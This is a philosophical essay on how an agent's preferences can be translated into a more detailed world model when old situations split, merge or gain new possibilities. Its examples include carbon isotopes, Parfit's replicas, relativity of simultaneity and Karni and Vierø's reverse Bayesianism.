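Some economists try to correct a much wider range of choices, including those that depend on how someone presents the options, by working out what the person would have chosen with perfect reasoning. This approach is called *preference purification*. Infante and colleagues argue that it assumes a perfectly rational agent trapped inside each person's ordinary psychology.

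One example is an experiment with coffee mugs. Some students chose between a mug and various amounts of money, and their median valuation of the mug was $3.12. Other students were given the mug and said at what prices they would sell it. Their median valuation was $7.12, even though both groups could leave with the same things. The difference seems irrational, but it does not show which valuation is wrong.

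They also imagine Joe, who chooses cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is displayed more prominently. SuperReasoner is like Joe, but has perfect reasoning, memory and self-control, and all the available information, including how healthy the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake. If these facts don't settle which is better for him, he makes no mistake by taking whichever is displayed more prominently. Joe may therefore have no hidden preference that an economist could discover.

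Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, replies that purification does not need an inner rational agent. He bases purification on structural rationality, usually understood as how well a person's attitudes fit together. This works well for the doctors, whose use of the bowls conflicts with their wish to keep patients healthy once they know about the mosquitoes. It is less helpful for the mugs, because a student could become consistent by either raising the lower valuation or lowering the higher one.

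Infante and colleagues accept that some mistakes are clear. Energy customers often fail to choose the cheapest tariff, even when the companies are selling the same thing. The Panama case is similar, because a doctor can count the patients who fall ill without first deciding what those patients ought to prefer.

### A rule for striking old preferences

These cases suggest a rule. The tester should strike an old preference only if she can:

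- name a belief that the agent relied on,
- show that the belief is false without using any view about what the agent should want, and
- show that correcting it would remove or reverse the preference, while the agent still wants the same things for their own sake.

She should then replace the old preference with the corrected one. For example, a translation of the doctors' values would have to rank having no bowls above having them.

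This rule keeps the mug valuations, because the students were not wrong about any fact. If one person gives both valuations, the tester can use the comparisons on which the two valuations agree. Under both, the person prefers the mug to $2 and $10 to the mug. The economists Bernheim and Rangel similarly propose relying on preferences that do not change with the context. They would also delete choices people made when they could not pay attention or process information properly. That seems too hasty for the ordering test, because a distracted person can still choose what she wants. Distraction is a good reason to check whether she held a false belief, but it does not show that she did.

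If an engineer did not have to name a belief, she could defend any bad translation by saying that the preferences it violates were mistakes. For example, she might defend Translation B by saying that the robot was wrong to prefer the sofa to the drain. But if the robot can get the coin out from under the sofa later, that preference was not a mistake.

If the robot learns that nothing can get a coin out from under that sofa, it should drop the preference, and Translation B correctly treats the two places alike. So the tester can make mistakes even if she looks only at outcomes. She has to ask whether the agent wanted an outcome for its own sake or because of what it expected to happen next.

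### When the mistake is part of the value

Some people want an outcome for its own sake, but only because of a false belief. Suppose a woman wants her neighbour to suffer because she thinks he poisoned her dog. She does not expect his suffering to lead to anything else. If he is innocent, the tester can remove her preference that he suffer and keep the more specific preference that whoever poisoned the dog should suffer.

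But she may have hated him for so long that she would still want him to suffer after learning the truth. The rule then keeps her preference, because correcting the belief does not remove it. This is the right result for a test of whether her values have stayed the same, though it may be a good reason for her to change them.

Preferences that change with new experience are also hard to handle. Williams notes that people can lose a desire when they imagine more concretely what satisfying it would involve. A student may want to be a surgeon until she watches an operation. If she thought surgery was bloodless, she was wrong about a fact. If she knew all the facts and found that she disliked the sight of blood, it is unclear whether she has corrected a mistake or acquired a new preference. The tester should probably keep the student's old preference in the record unless the tester can name something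 she falsely believed.

The rule gives no answer when the false belief is part of how the agent describes what it wants. Many nineteenth-century doctors believed that foul air caused fevers. Suppose one of them comes to hate foul air for its own sake, and sees a bad smell and the power to make people ill as the same thing. He then learns that a smelly ward can be safe and a fresh one can be full of infected mosquitoes.

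The tester could ask the man whether he would have minded foul air that made nobody ill. He might reply that such air would not have been foul. He clearly prefers fresh, safe wards to smelly, dangerous ones, but he never compared a smelly, safe ward with a fresh, dangerous one. Removing his false belief about foul air therefore doesn't give the tester a ranking of outcomes from which to work out the answer. Translating his values into avoiding smells would fit all his old preferences, and so would translating them into avoiding mosquitoes.

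She can require a translation to keep the doctor's clear preference, and she can leave the other comparison out of the test. The doctor can still decide what he thinks about that comparison now. He will probably choose the smelly, safe ward, since he also wants his patients to live, but that choice would not show that avoiding illness was all he meant when he said he hated foul air.

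## When one old situation becomes several

The new model splits the foul air that the doctor hated into two things, a bad smell and an infection. His problem came from a false belief, but an old situation can also split when the agent was right about everything it could describe. When a situation splits, there is no single *x*′ to test. The tester then has to decide what it means for a group of states to outrank another state, and whoever writes the translation has to decide how much to value each state in the group.

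### Isotopes, chillies and chimpanzees

Once Arbital's diamond-making agent learns nuclear physics, it can see that carbon atoms differ. About 99% have six protons and six neutrons (carbon-12), but a tiny fraction have six protons and eight neutrons (carbon-14). Carbon-14 forms the same chemical bonds, so it can make the same crystal, only heavier. The agent has to decide whether a carbon-14 diamond counts as a diamond.

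Anyone who writes a new definition of carbon settles this question, perhaps without noticing. Arbital's six-proton definition includes carbon-14, but its description of carbon as having six of each of three kinds of particle excludes it, because carbon-14 has two extra neutrons. If carbon-12 were the only isotope, both definitions would cover the same atoms.

Part of the question may be factual. Carbon-14 is radioactive, and half of it turns into nitrogen in about 5,700 years. An agent that wants its diamonds to last therefore has a reason to prefer carbon-12 without acquiring any new values. An agent that only wants as many diamonds as possible at one moment has no such reason.

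A single word can also cover two different things. Someone may value "warmth" and use the word for the heat of both a fireplace and chilli peppers. The fire's heat is the motion of particles, while a chilli contains a chemical that triggers some of the same nerves. By default, Arbital would treat these as two physical kinds of valuable warmth. But learning this might change how the person feels about one of them, and then it is less obvious which physical things should count as valuable.

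The third example is the category "person". People are used to valuing whole human minds. Once they think of a mind as a set of abilities and brain regions, they have to decide how to value a creature that has only some of them. Chimpanzees can plan and feel empathy, but they have a smaller frontal cortex and no recursive language, in which phrases can contain other phrases. Defining "person" in terms of these parts implies a view on whether chimpanzees count as persons.

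Arbital calls the chimpanzee case exactly analogous to the problem of carbon-14, but the two differ in a way that matters for the ordering test. The diamond agent already counted carbon-14 as carbon, because it could not tell the isotopes apart. People could always tell chimpanzees from humans, and most valued chimpanzees less, so the tester has an old ranking of the two to check. The idea of a person is what splits, since it turns out to combine abilities that can occur separately.

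### When does a split case outrank another?

Suppose the agent preferred A to B in its old model. In the new model, A splits into two states, and a translation values one at 10 and the other at 0. B has a single counterpart worth 4. Whether the translation passes depends on how the tester reads "A outranks B":

| A outranks B if | Equal weights | Weight of 0.3 on the good part |
|---|---|---|
| every part of A is worth more than B | Fails (0 is below 4) | Fails (0 is below 4) |
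| the weighted average of A's parts is above B | Passes (5 is above 4) | Fails (3 is below 4) |
| the typical part of A is worth more than B | Unclear, as neither part is typical | Fails (0 is below 4) |

The weights are the probabilities of the two parts if A is true. The last row treats the more probable part as the typical one.

#### Every part

On the strictest reading, the translation fails even if the bad part of A is extremely rare. If B splits too, A's worst part must be worth more than B's best part. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes a similar rule, in which each option has a range of values instead of a single number, and one option is better than another only if its whole range lies above the other's.

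If the tester also applies this reading to "at least as good as", every part of A would have to be at least as good as every other part, because A is at least as good as itself. All the parts would then need the same value, and only the pullback and rescaled versions of it could pass. To allow any other translation, she has to apply the reading only to strict preferences.

Even then it may require more than people mean. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson once told his wife that a round table would be better than a square one for their living room. He meant that a round table would be better than a square table of about the same height, wood, finish and price, not that any round table would be better than any square one.

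The tester can also make this kind of matched comparison if A and B split by the same distinction. Suppose the spare-change robot gets a better camera and can now tell clean coins from dirty ones. A translation assigns a clean coin a value of 10 in the jar and 4 under the sofa, and a dirty coin 3 in the jar and 1 under the sofa. It fails the strictest reading, because a dirty coin in the jar is worth less than a clean one under the sofa. But it passes if the tester compares clean coins with clean coins and dirty coins with dirty coins, because each kind is worth more in the jar.

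#### The weighted average

Averaging makes sense if the agent used to choose A without being able to tell its parts apart, because it was unknowingly choosing a lottery between them. Jeffrey used the same calculation for propositions. With equal weights, A is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, and it stays above B as long as the good part's weight is more than 0.4.

As with propositions, new evidence can change the result. If it lowers the good part's weight from 0.5 to 0.3, a translation that used to pass will fail. The Panama doctors were mistaken about the risk of fever, but they had already said how much they valued each outcome. The translation's designer might say that the agent made the same kind of mistake about how often A takes its good form, but the agent never said that the second part of A was worth 0, and this is the number the tester is trying to check.

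The designer could also raise the good part's value from 10 to 14. The average would then be 0.3 × 14 = 4.2, and the translation would pass again.

Giving the parts equal weights for lack of better information isn't neutral either. If the agent discovers that the bad part consists of two kinds, both worth 0, equal weights for all three states give an average of about 3.3. The translation now fails because the bad part is described in more detail. How an agent should adjust its probabilities when its model becomes finer is a separate question about awareness growth.

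#### The typical part

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preference Logic* gives the example of a man who generally prefers red wine to white, but not when the red is poisonous and the white is not. He might mean that he prefers red when all else is equal, or when all else is normal. On the second interpretation, the poisoned bottle is no exception to his preference, because he was talking about normal wine.

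The typical reading and the average can disagree. If the good part of A is worth 10 with a weight of 0.45 and the other part is worth 0, the average is 4.5 and the translation passes on the average. It fails on the typical reading because the part worth 0 is more common. If the good part has a weight of 0.7 and the other part is worth −20, the average is 1, so the translation fails on the average, but it passes on the typical reading because the more common part is worth 10.

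A test on typical parts does not check the unusual ones. A translation could rank poisoned red wine above everything else and still pass, and the agent would then seek it out. A test on the average has the same weakness to a lesser degree, because a rare part hardly affects the average. This didn't matter while the agent could not tell the parts apart, but its new model may let it choose a rare part on purpose.

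The average is the best reading for an agent like the robot, which already compares lotteries, if there is good evidence for the weights. The typical reading is closer to what people mean by most of their general preferences. With either reading, the tester should also look at the value of each part separately, starting with those the agent could now bring about deliberately.

### What each part is worth

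#### The same value for all

The pullback gives each new situation the value of the old one it came from. If the diamond agent valued a carbon atom in a diamond at 1, it now values a carbon-12 atom and a carbon-14 atom in a diamond at 1 each. This translation passes the test under all three readings.

People often want the new situations to be treated alike. Pärnpuu discusses pain, which can arise from different physical states in different people, or in a human and a chimpanzee. Two people who burn themselves on the same stove may have different patterns of brain activity. An agent that wants to prevent pain should recognise that both are in pain, even if its new model describes their brains differently.

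The main complaint about the pullback is that it treats any difference the old model could not represent as worthless. Suppose the robot wants coins close to the jar and loses one point for each metre between a coin and the jar. Its old camera measured distance only in whole metres, rounding down, but its new one measures centimetres. Under the pullback, moving a coin from 199 to 100 centimetres away gains nothing, but moving it one centimetre closer gains a full point. The robot ignored centimetres because it could not measure them, so its past indifference is weak evidence that they don't matter.

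#### Value only for the part that carried the old role

Another approach is to ask why the old category was valued and then value only the parts that fit that reason. Someone who valued warmth because it kept her house from freezing should value the heat of the fire but not the heat of the chilli. If she valued it because she liked the burning sensation, she should value both. Similarly, the diamond agent should value carbon-14 if it cared about how atoms bond, but perhaps not if it wanted a crystal that would last for ever.

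This approach avoids rewarding things that share only a name or a superficial feature. But the old category may have had more than one role. De Blanc suggests, "stretching plausibility a bit", that the agent in the lengthened corridor might stop in the fourth cell from the left instead of continuing to the new right end. The fourth cell was the right end of the old corridor, so the agent's old preferences didn't distinguish between the two descriptions.

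The agent might also find one part that carries the role and overlook the others. In Pärnpuu's example, an agent may know that one gene can lead to blue eyes without knowing that other genes also affect eye colour. It would not realise that it was dealing with a split. If its goal concerned people with blue eyes, it might give all the value to those with the gene it knew about.

#### Graded value

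The parts can also have different values, depending on how much of what matters each one has. In the camera example, the robot could lose 0.01 points for each centimetre. Every position in a nearer metre would still rank above every position in a farther one, so this translation passes even the strictest reading for strict preferences. If all positions within a metre are equally likely, it also passes the lottery test on average, because each metre's average value is 0.495 points below its old value, which leaves the gaps between metres unchanged.

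Grading works well here because the robot was already using distance as a scale. In the isotope case, the agent could grade atoms by weight, but it wasn't using that scale before, so its old preferences don't show whether heavier carbon would be better or worse.

There are too many possible scales for grading minds. Suppose planning, empathy and recursive language each count for a third of the value of a person. A chimpanzee, which has the first two but not the third, is then worth two-thirds of a person, and if values add up, two chimpanzees are worth more than one human. If language counts for 90% instead, it takes more than ten chimpanzees to outweigh a human. Grading avoids a sharp line between persons and everything else, but someone has to choose these numbers.

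### Why the old ordering cannot choose

The old ordering ranks A but not its parts. With equal weights, A ranks above B whether a translation values the two parts at 10 and 0 or at 0 and 10. Both translations therefore pass on the average reading, even though they rank the parts in opposite orders. A pullback that values both parts at 10 also passes.

Learning more facts may not settle the matter. Arbital's discussion of chimpanzees assumes that we already know which abilities and brain regions they have. People who agree on all of this can still disagree about how much to care about chimpanzees, so the article describes translating a utility function into a finer model as partly a decision about values.

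Pärnpuu suggests that an agent could choose among new categories by asking which one best explains a situation. This test can show that carbon-12 and carbon-14 behave alike in chemistry but differently in radioactive decay, which matters for dating an old bone but can often be ignored by a chemist. Even if a distinction improves predictions, that does not determine whether an agent that values diamonds should care about it.

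Some agents may already have an answer that their stated preferences leave out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes between gaps in a ranking that a person can fill in exactly one way, gaps she can fill in several ways, and gaps she cannot fill at all. The man who prefers red wine has the first kind of gap. He may never have mentioned poison, but he could say at once that he does not want it. The diamond agent has the second kind. Its formula had one symbol for carbon and contained no preference about neutrons, so whoever fills that gap adds to the agent's values.

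### Equal value as the default

Someone who accepts all this could still argue that equal value is the least arbitrary choice, because the other approaches require a reason to favour one part, and often a number for how much to favour it. Equal value also fits Arbital's aim of resolving the tension between old values and a new picture of the world with as little added complexity as possible. If you had grown up knowing about isotopes, you would probably not have developed a strong preference for diamonds with fewer neutrons.

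Giving the parts equal value also avoids the problem with weights. If both parts of A are worth 10, their average is 10 whatever their probabilities, and dividing one part further does not change the average. The agent will make the same choices as before when it has the same options and the same beliefs about what they lead to.

But giving the parts equal value is still a judgement about them. It implies that the agent should exchange all of one part for the other in return for the smallest benefit. That seems harmless for carbon isotopes but absurd for wine. If an agent preferred red wine to white and its old model classified bottles only by colour, the pullback would assign a poisoned bottle of red the same value as an ordinary one, and a higher value than a safe bottle of white.

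A defender of the default can reasonably reply that an agent that serves wine to guests probably already prefers them alive. Its old model could represent a guest who drinks red wine and lives, and one who drinks it and dies, as separate cases with different values. If a guest drinks poison in the new model, a correct map would send that state to the second case, and the pullback would give it the same low value. The bottles get equal value only if the agent ignores their effects on people. The default is therefore most reasonable when a new distinction has no connection to anything else the agent values.

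Where there may be such a connection, Arbital suggests separating the routine part of the translation from the doubtful cases. An engineer could first work out how to define carbon if carbon-12 were the only isotope, make sure the new utility function covers at least carbon-12, and then have the agent identify the other isotopes and ask about them.

The agent still needs some value for the doubtful cases while it waits for an answer. If it values carbon-14 diamonds at zero, it may break them up for other uses, and if it values them fully, it may produce many that nobody wants. Either mistake would be fairly easy to correct. But if it temporarily values chimpanzees at zero, it could allow deaths that can't be undone once it has an answer. Valuing them fully would prevent that, but could also lead the agent to save two chimpanzees instead of one human.

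## When the new model erases an old distinction

A better model can also merge two old situations into one, as when people learned that the morning star and the evening star are both Venus. After some merges, no translation can pass the ordering test.

### Which merges are harmless

Suppose every old case has exactly one counterpart in the new model, although different old cases may share one. Then a translation that passes the ordering test exists if and only if any two old cases that share a counterpart had equal utility.

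To prove the "only if" part, suppose that V passes and that *x* and *y* merge, so *x*′ and *y*′ are the same state. Then V(*x*′) = V(*y*′), so V(*x*′) ≥ V(*y*′) and V(*y*′) ≥ V(*x*′). Since V passes, U(*x*) ≥ U(*y*) and U(*y*) ≥ U(*x*), so U(*x*) = U(*y*).

For the "if" part, suppose that merged cases always had equal utility. The engineer can then give each counterpart the utility shared by the old cases that correspond to it. This makes V(*x*′) = U(*x*) for every old case, so V ranks the counterparts as U ranked the old cases. V also passes the lottery test, because it keeps the old utilities. New states that correspond to no old case can have any value.

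Someone who learns that the two "stars" are both Venus loses nothing if she never cared which one a probe landed on, and has a problem only if she preferred one of them.

### How one merge creates a contradiction

Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C, then learns that A and C are the same situation, D, while B corresponds to a separate situation, B′. The test requires D to rank above B′ because the agent preferred A to B, but it also requires B′ to rank above D because the agent preferred B to C.

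If the old utilities were 3, 2 and 1, the engineer might try giving D the value of A, the value of C or their average:

| Value of D | A above B | B above C | A above C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Kept | Reversed | Becomes a tie |
| 2 (average) | Becomes a tie | Becomes a tie | Becomes a tie |
| 1 | Reversed | Kept | Becomes a tie |

Averaging the utilities of A and C puts D level with B′, which neither reverses nor keeps any of the old preferences. The result also depends on the sizes of the gaps between utilities. Utilities of 10, 2 and 1 for A, B and C express the same order, but the average of A and C is then 5.5, which puts D well above B′. An agent that has only an ordering therefore can't compute an average.

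The number of broken preferences grows with the number of old cases ranked between A and C. If there were a hundred, any value for D would break at least 101 old preferences, one for each case in between and one for A over C.

Cases outside that range do not create this conflict. If the agent had valued a fourth case, E, at 5, it would have preferred E to both A and C, so a translation can and should rank E's counterpart above D. The tester can therefore use a reduced test that requires a translation to keep every comparison on which the merged cases agree. If the other cases keep their old values, D can be worth anything from 1 to 3, but a translation that makes it worth 6 fails.

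### Particles without labels

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Identity and Individuality in Quantum Theory* (2000) describes a merge in physics. In classical physics, there are four ways to arrange two particles of the same kind in two boxes, because it matters which particle is in which box. For one family of quantum particles, which includes photons, there are only three: both on the left, both on the right, or one in each.

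Suppose an agent wants particle 1 to be on the left and doesn't care about particle 2.

| Old case | Old utility | New state | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both on the left | 1 | Two on the left | 1 |
| 1 on the left, 2 on the right | 1 | One in each box | 0.5 |
| 2 on the left, 1 on the right | 0 | One in each box | 0.5 |
| Both on the right | 0 | Two on the right | 0 |

The new model merges the two middle cases because it has no state in which "this one" is on the left and "that one" is on the right. The agent valued those cases differently, so no translation of its values can preserve its old preference ordering. The physicist Hermann Weyl compared such particles to identical twins, Mike and Ike, neither of whom could always say which twin he was.

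The number of arrangements affects what physicists observe. If all the arrangements are equally likely, the chance of finding one particle in each box is 1/2 in the classical case and 1/3 for particles like photons. Unlike photons, two electrons can't share a state. If each box stands for a single state, each always holds one electron, and the agent has nothing to choose between.

### Rest and simultaneity

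Newton believed in absolute space, so he could distinguish a universe at rest from the same universe drifting steadily in one direction. Relativity has no such distinction. It also has no absolute fact about whether two distant events happen at the same time, so observers moving relative to each other can disagree about which came first without any of them being wrong.

A LessWrong post, *Utilitarianism and Relativity Realism*, shows how erasing a distinction can affect values. Surgeons implant devices in two people who are in comas but conscious. After ten minutes, one device starts to deliver bursts of euphoria and the other bursts of discomfort. The two effects cancel out, so implanting both is neutral. But most people would think it better if the discomfort started later.

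Now suppose the two people are on spaceships that pass each other at about 87% of the speed of light, and both receive their implants at that moment. Measured from either ship, the other ship's clocks run at half speed. From the first ship, the euphoria starts after ten minutes and the discomfort after twenty, so implanting both devices seems good. From the other ship, the discomfort starts first, so implanting both seems bad.

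According to the post, the same observations also fit a theory with one true rest frame that nobody can detect. An agent whose old model is that theory distinguishes between a case in which the first ship is truly at rest and the pleasure really comes first, and a case in which the pain really comes first. In relativity these are a single case, so if the agent preferred pleasure to come first, it can't keep its whole ordering.

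Relativity preserves some facts about order. If a light signal could travel from one event to another, all observers agree which came first, so a patient can still want the anaesthetic before the operation.

### Copies and the self label

In *The Unimportance of Identity*, the philosopher Derek Parfit imagines a machine on Earth that records the state of all his cells while destroying his body. A machine on Mars then uses this record to build an exact copy of him, which seems to remember his life. Someone who uses the machine and believes that each person is an indivisible soul sees two possibilities. Either he wakes up on Mars, which he might value at 10, or he dies and a replica wakes up, which he might value at 0.

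Parfit finds no good evidence for such souls. He thinks a person's existence just consists in the existence of a body and a series of thoughts, experiences and other events. If he is right, the two cases are the same course of events, and someone who knows what will happen to the cells and the memories has no further fact to learn about whether the person on Mars will be him. He is only asking how to describe what happens, much as he might ask whether he still has the same audio system after replacing half its parts.

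A similar problem affects ordinary selfishness. In his post about the spare-change robot, Wei Dai wrote that a person can be selfish simply by treating the object labelled "self" in her world model differently from other objects. Physics has no such label, so an AI whose model consisted only of particles would need a detailed description of itself to know whom to favour.

Even a detailed description of the world may not distinguish between outcomes a person cares about if there are perfect copies of her. Suppose two copies of a woman wake up in identical rooms, and a waiter is about to bring breakfast to room 1 only. Each copy would rather be in room 1. But "I am in room 1" and "I am in room 2" correspond to the same arrangement of particles.

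### Dropping the preference

An agent in any of these situations could stop caring about the erased distinction. This seems right if the distinction never existed, because nothing the agent did could have brought about A instead of C. Parfit argues more generally that if one fact just consists in certain others, only those other facts can matter, so we should ask whether they matter by themselves. His example is someone who is permanently unconscious but whose heart still beats. If the heartbeat has no value by itself, he thinks that being able to call the patient "alive" can't give it value.

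The philosopher Mark Johnston objects that this argument would imply that nothing matters, since everything consists of particles whose movements don't matter by themselves. Parfit replies that his argument relies on a closer relation than being made of particles. Someone who knows all the facts about bodily and mental continuity, and who understands the word "person", can work out who is who, but knowing how the particles in a person's body move, and what our words mean, would not reveal everything important about that person. For the tester, this means that two situations don't merge just because both consist of particles. A warm summer and a cold winter remain as different as before.

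An agent can also drop too many preferences. If the agent with the two boxes becomes indifferent to all three arrangements, it loses its preference for having both particles on the left over having both on the right. Those two arrangements are still distinct in the new model, so this translation fails even the reduced test. The agent could defend the translation only by arguing that it cared about particle 1 as an individual, and that no such individual exists.

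Moral conclusions may also need a separate argument. Parfit thought his view of identity should make people give less moral weight to the separateness of persons. Steuwer (2020), in *Why It Does Not Matter What Matters*, argues that this doesn't follow, even if Parfit is right about what matters to someone thinking about her own future. Merging "me" and "my replica" into one category doesn't put my neighbour in that category too.

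### Moving the preference to a real difference nearby

The new model often contains a difference close to the one it erased. If the machine on Earth leaves Parfit's body intact, there will be two people with the same memories but different histories. One has lived on Earth for years, and the other came out of a machine on Mars this morning. His children could prefer the one who brought them up even if they don't believe in souls. Physicists can tell even electrons apart by location, such as one in their laboratory and one in the Andromeda galaxy.

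Several replies to *Utilitarianism and Relativity Realism* suggest measuring time by each person's own experience. Each device then starts after ten minutes on its wearer's clock, so all observers agree that the two effects cancel out again. Other replies suggest that people want a cure for cancer soon because patients suffer while they wait, or because something might go wrong in the meantime. Neither reason depends on an absolute order of events.

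The best argument for this response is that it keeps what the agent could have noticed or affected. A distinction doesn't have to be part of basic physics to deserve concern. In *Reasons and reductionism*, Johnston (1992) writes that when our practical concerns survive criticism, the boundaries they mark are "as 'deep' as anything ever gets".

But the nearby difference may be too small to matter as much as the old one did. Parfit imagines surgeons who replace all his defective brain cells with healthy duplicates. They could do this in a hundred operations, replacing a hundredth of the brain each time, or in one operation, removing all the old parts before inserting any new ones. On the view that a person lasts as long as his brain does, he survives the hundred operations but not the single one. Yet he ends up with the same new cells either way. Parfit doubts that the order of removing and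 inserting cells could matter as much as life and death.

There may also be no real difference that determines which later thing is the earlier one. When two electrons interact, there is usually no fact about which outgoing electron is which incoming one, unless a property such as spin direction has distinguished them throughout. Tracing a person's history doesn't always lead to one person either. If surgeons transplanted each half of Parfit's brain into a different body, and each half could support his whole mental life, he would have the same relation to both of the people who woke up. Parfit concludes that this relation, rather than identity, is what matters.

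Measuring time by people's own clocks requires a common starting point, like the moment when the ships passed. For people who never met, the agent might use cosmic time, which physicists can define in some highly symmetrical models of the universe. In 1936 the physicist James Jeans thought this restored an absolute past, present and future. *Not-so-Absolute Cosmic Simultaneity* argues against this, on the grounds that whether two events are absolutely simultaneous should not depend on anything causally unconnected with them. For example, whether a trumpeter's fingers move at the same moment should not depend on whether a mouse jumps in a distant star system. Some versions of cosmic time fail this condition. An agent could still rank events by cosmic time, but that would be a substitute for the absolute order it used to care about.

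The engineer needs a reason for choosing a particular substitute. Moving the preference to it changes the map, because A and C now have different counterparts. With enough freedom to change the map, she could make almost any translation pass the test.

### Averaging the merged cases

Averaging suits an agent that could never tell the merged cases apart. Suppose the agent with the two boxes didn't know which particle was which, and thought both possibilities equally likely. It would already have valued "one in each box" at 0.5. The averaged translation keeps that value, so the agent's choices stay the same if its other beliefs do.

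However, the agent's goal has changed. It used to care about one particular particle. The averaged values in the table amount to half a point for each particle on the left, so the agent now wants as many there as possible, whichever they are.

The weights are also hard to justify. Suppose one traveller was 90% sure that his soul would go to Mars, and another was 10% sure. Both valued waking up there at 10 and dying at 0. After they accept Parfit's view, averaging makes the same trip worth 9 to the first traveller and 1 to the second. They now agree about all the facts and used to value the same outcomes equally, so the difference comes only from how likely each once thought it was that his soul would go to Mars.

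For the spaceships, one commenter suggests averaging over all frames of reference, with more weight on those with simpler descriptions. But no set of weights that adds up to 1 can treat all frames alike, because there are infinitely many frames, with speeds arbitrarily close to that of light. The average therefore favours some frames over others, much as the old theory favoured its true rest frame.

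### Concluding that the new model leaves something out

Sometimes the better conclusion is that the new model is incomplete. Parfit imagines scientists who know everything about the behaviour and nerves of an unfamiliar creature that wriggles after an injury. They ask whether it is in great pain or feels nothing. A behaviourist might answer that these are two descriptions of the same state. Parfit finds this incredible, although he says almost the same thing about personal identity. People know from their own lives that pain is more than behaviour, so they have good reason to distrust a model that treats agony and feeling nothing as the same state.

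The self label is another good candidate. A floor plan can show every room correctly without showing where the visitor is. If the woman waiting for breakfast adds a "you are here" mark to her model, "I am in room 1" and "I am in room 2" become different cases again, even though the physics hasn't changed. The mark helps once she has woken up in one of the rooms. It may not help before the copying, when she asks which of the two people she will become, because Parfit would say there is no fact for the mark to show.

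Physics leaves some room for this response. David Bohm's interpretation of quantum mechanics gives each particle a definite path, which could identify it. The smaller number of arrangements might also mean only that some states are unavailable to particles, which could still be individuals. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, physics alone doesn't decide between these views. *Utilitarianism and Relativity Realism* takes a similar way out and prefers to believe in an undetectable rest frame.

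A commenter on that post objects that nobody can learn physics by doing moral philosophy. Another answers that if a theory implies something false, we should trust the theory less, whatever the falsehood is about. The logic is sound, but it depends on the claim that pleasure is better when it comes earlier in an absolute sense, and the only support for that claim is the preference in question. An agent could protect any preference this way, including a wish for its house to be at absolute rest. Even if a true rest frame existed, the agent could never find out whether it had got what it wanted.

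### Whether the translation or the old preference is at fault

When a new model merges cases that the agent ranked differently, every translation fails the full test, so failing it can't show that one translation is worse than another. The failure may still mean that the engineer's map is too coarse. For example, a map that identifies wedding rings only by their shape and metal merges the original with its duplicate, even though the new model may record which one was at the wedding. In that case, she should correct the map and run the test again.

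If the model itself has no such difference, the tester should look for evidence of the distinction that doesn't come from the preference. People have such evidence for pain, but not for absolute rest. If there is no such evidence, the old preference is at fault, because the agent was comparing a situation with itself. This is a deeper error than one about cause and effect, which leaves the agent with the same outcomes to choose between. The tester should remove the preference for A over C and test translations against the remaining preferences. Failing this reduced test still counts against a translation.

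The reduced test leaves the choice between D and B′ open, and the agent's feelings may be a poor guide to it. Parfit (1987) accepted that being replaced by a replica would be about as good as ordinary survival, but admitted he would find this hard to believe. If someone still dreads the machine after accepting that view, the tester could ask whether he would also refuse the surgery that replaces his whole brain at once. If he would accept the surgery, he probably doesn't care about keeping the same brain for its own sake, and his dread of the machine may be left over from his belief in souls. If he would refuse both, he may really value his brain's continued existence, and a translation can preserve that value.

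## When the new model adds possibilities

A merge leaves the new model with fewer situations than the old one, but a better model can also have more. Karni and Vierø give the example of Columbus, who set out to find a sea route to India. He presumably considered that he might reach India, turn back or drown, but he could not have considered landing on a continent he had never heard of.

When an agent starts to consider such possibilities, economists and philosophers call it *awareness growth*. The ordinary rule for learning, *Bayesian conditionalisation*, does not cover this. Under that rule, an agent that learns a fact discards the possibilities the fact rules out and scales up the probabilities of the rest in proportion. This cannot add new possibilities.

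Karni and Vierø's 2013 theory adds a rule for extending the list of possibilities. One of its axioms requires the agent to keep certain old preferences, so a tester can work out exactly what keeping them commits the agent to.

### States built from acts and consequences

Karni and Vierø build states from the acts an agent can perform and the consequences it can imagine. Each state specifies what consequence every act would have. Two acts and two consequences give 2 × 2 = 4 states, and a third consequence raises the number to 3 × 3 = 9. If the agent discovers a third act instead, there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 states. Each old state divides in two because it did not specify which of the two consequences the new act would have.

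Suppose the spare-change robot can go after a coin under the sofa with a hook or a magnet. In its old model, the coin either ends up in the jar or stays where it is. The robot then gets a better model of the floor, in which a coin can also fall through a crack between the boards. (The probabilities are invented.)

| State | Result of using the hook | Result of using the magnet | Old probability | New probability |
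|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Jar | Jar | 0.4 | 0.32 |
| 2 | Jar | Sofa | 0.3 | 0.24 |
| 3 | Sofa | Jar | 0.2 | 0.16 |
| 4 | Sofa | Sofa | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| 5 to 9 | Crack with at least one tool | Crack with at least one tool | None | 0.2 in total |

The new states have a total probability of 0.2, so the robot multiplies each old probability by 0.8. State 1 therefore remains four times as likely as state 4. Karni and Vierø call this rule *reverse Bayesianism*. If the robot later learned that the floor had no cracks, conditionalisation would restore the old probabilities.

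The rule does not determine how much probability the new states should get. Karni and Vierø reply that standard Bayesian theory does not determine an agent's starting probabilities either.

### The axioms and the theorem

In this theory the agent ranks bets, which assign a lottery over consequences to each state. It maximises expected utility before and after its awareness grows, and the value of a consequence does not depend on the state where it occurs. Two further axioms connect the old preferences with the new ones. The symbol ≽ means "at least as good as" before the change, and ≽* means the same relation afterwards.

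*Invariant risk preferences* requires that, for any lotteries *p* and *q* over the old consequences,

*p* ≽ *q* exactly when *p* ≽* *q*.

This is the lottery test, with each old consequence as its own counterpart.

*Awareness consistency* concerns bets. Let *f* and *g* be two old bets. Let *f*\* and *g*\* be new bets that pay the same as *f* and *g* in the old states, and the same as each other in every new state. Then

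*f* ≽ *g* exactly when *f*\* ≽* *g*\*.

For example, if the robot prefers a bet that wins a prize in state 1 to one that wins it in state 2, it should still prefer the first bet after learning about the crack, provided both bets pay the same if a coin falls through.

Karni and Vierø proved that an agent satisfies these axioms exactly when two things hold. Its utilities for the old consequences stay the same, apart from the usual choice of scale and zero point. And for any old states *s* and *t* that it considered possible, with π for the old probabilities and π* for the new ones,

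π*(*s*) / π*(*t*) = π(*s*) / π(*t*).

The main idea of the proof is that the new states cancel out. They add equal amounts to both expected utilities, because *f*\* and *g*\* have the same payoffs in them. The rest of the comparison involves only old states, and it must match the agent's old preference for every pair of bets. An agent's ranking of all such bets determines its utilities and relative probabilities, so neither can have changed.

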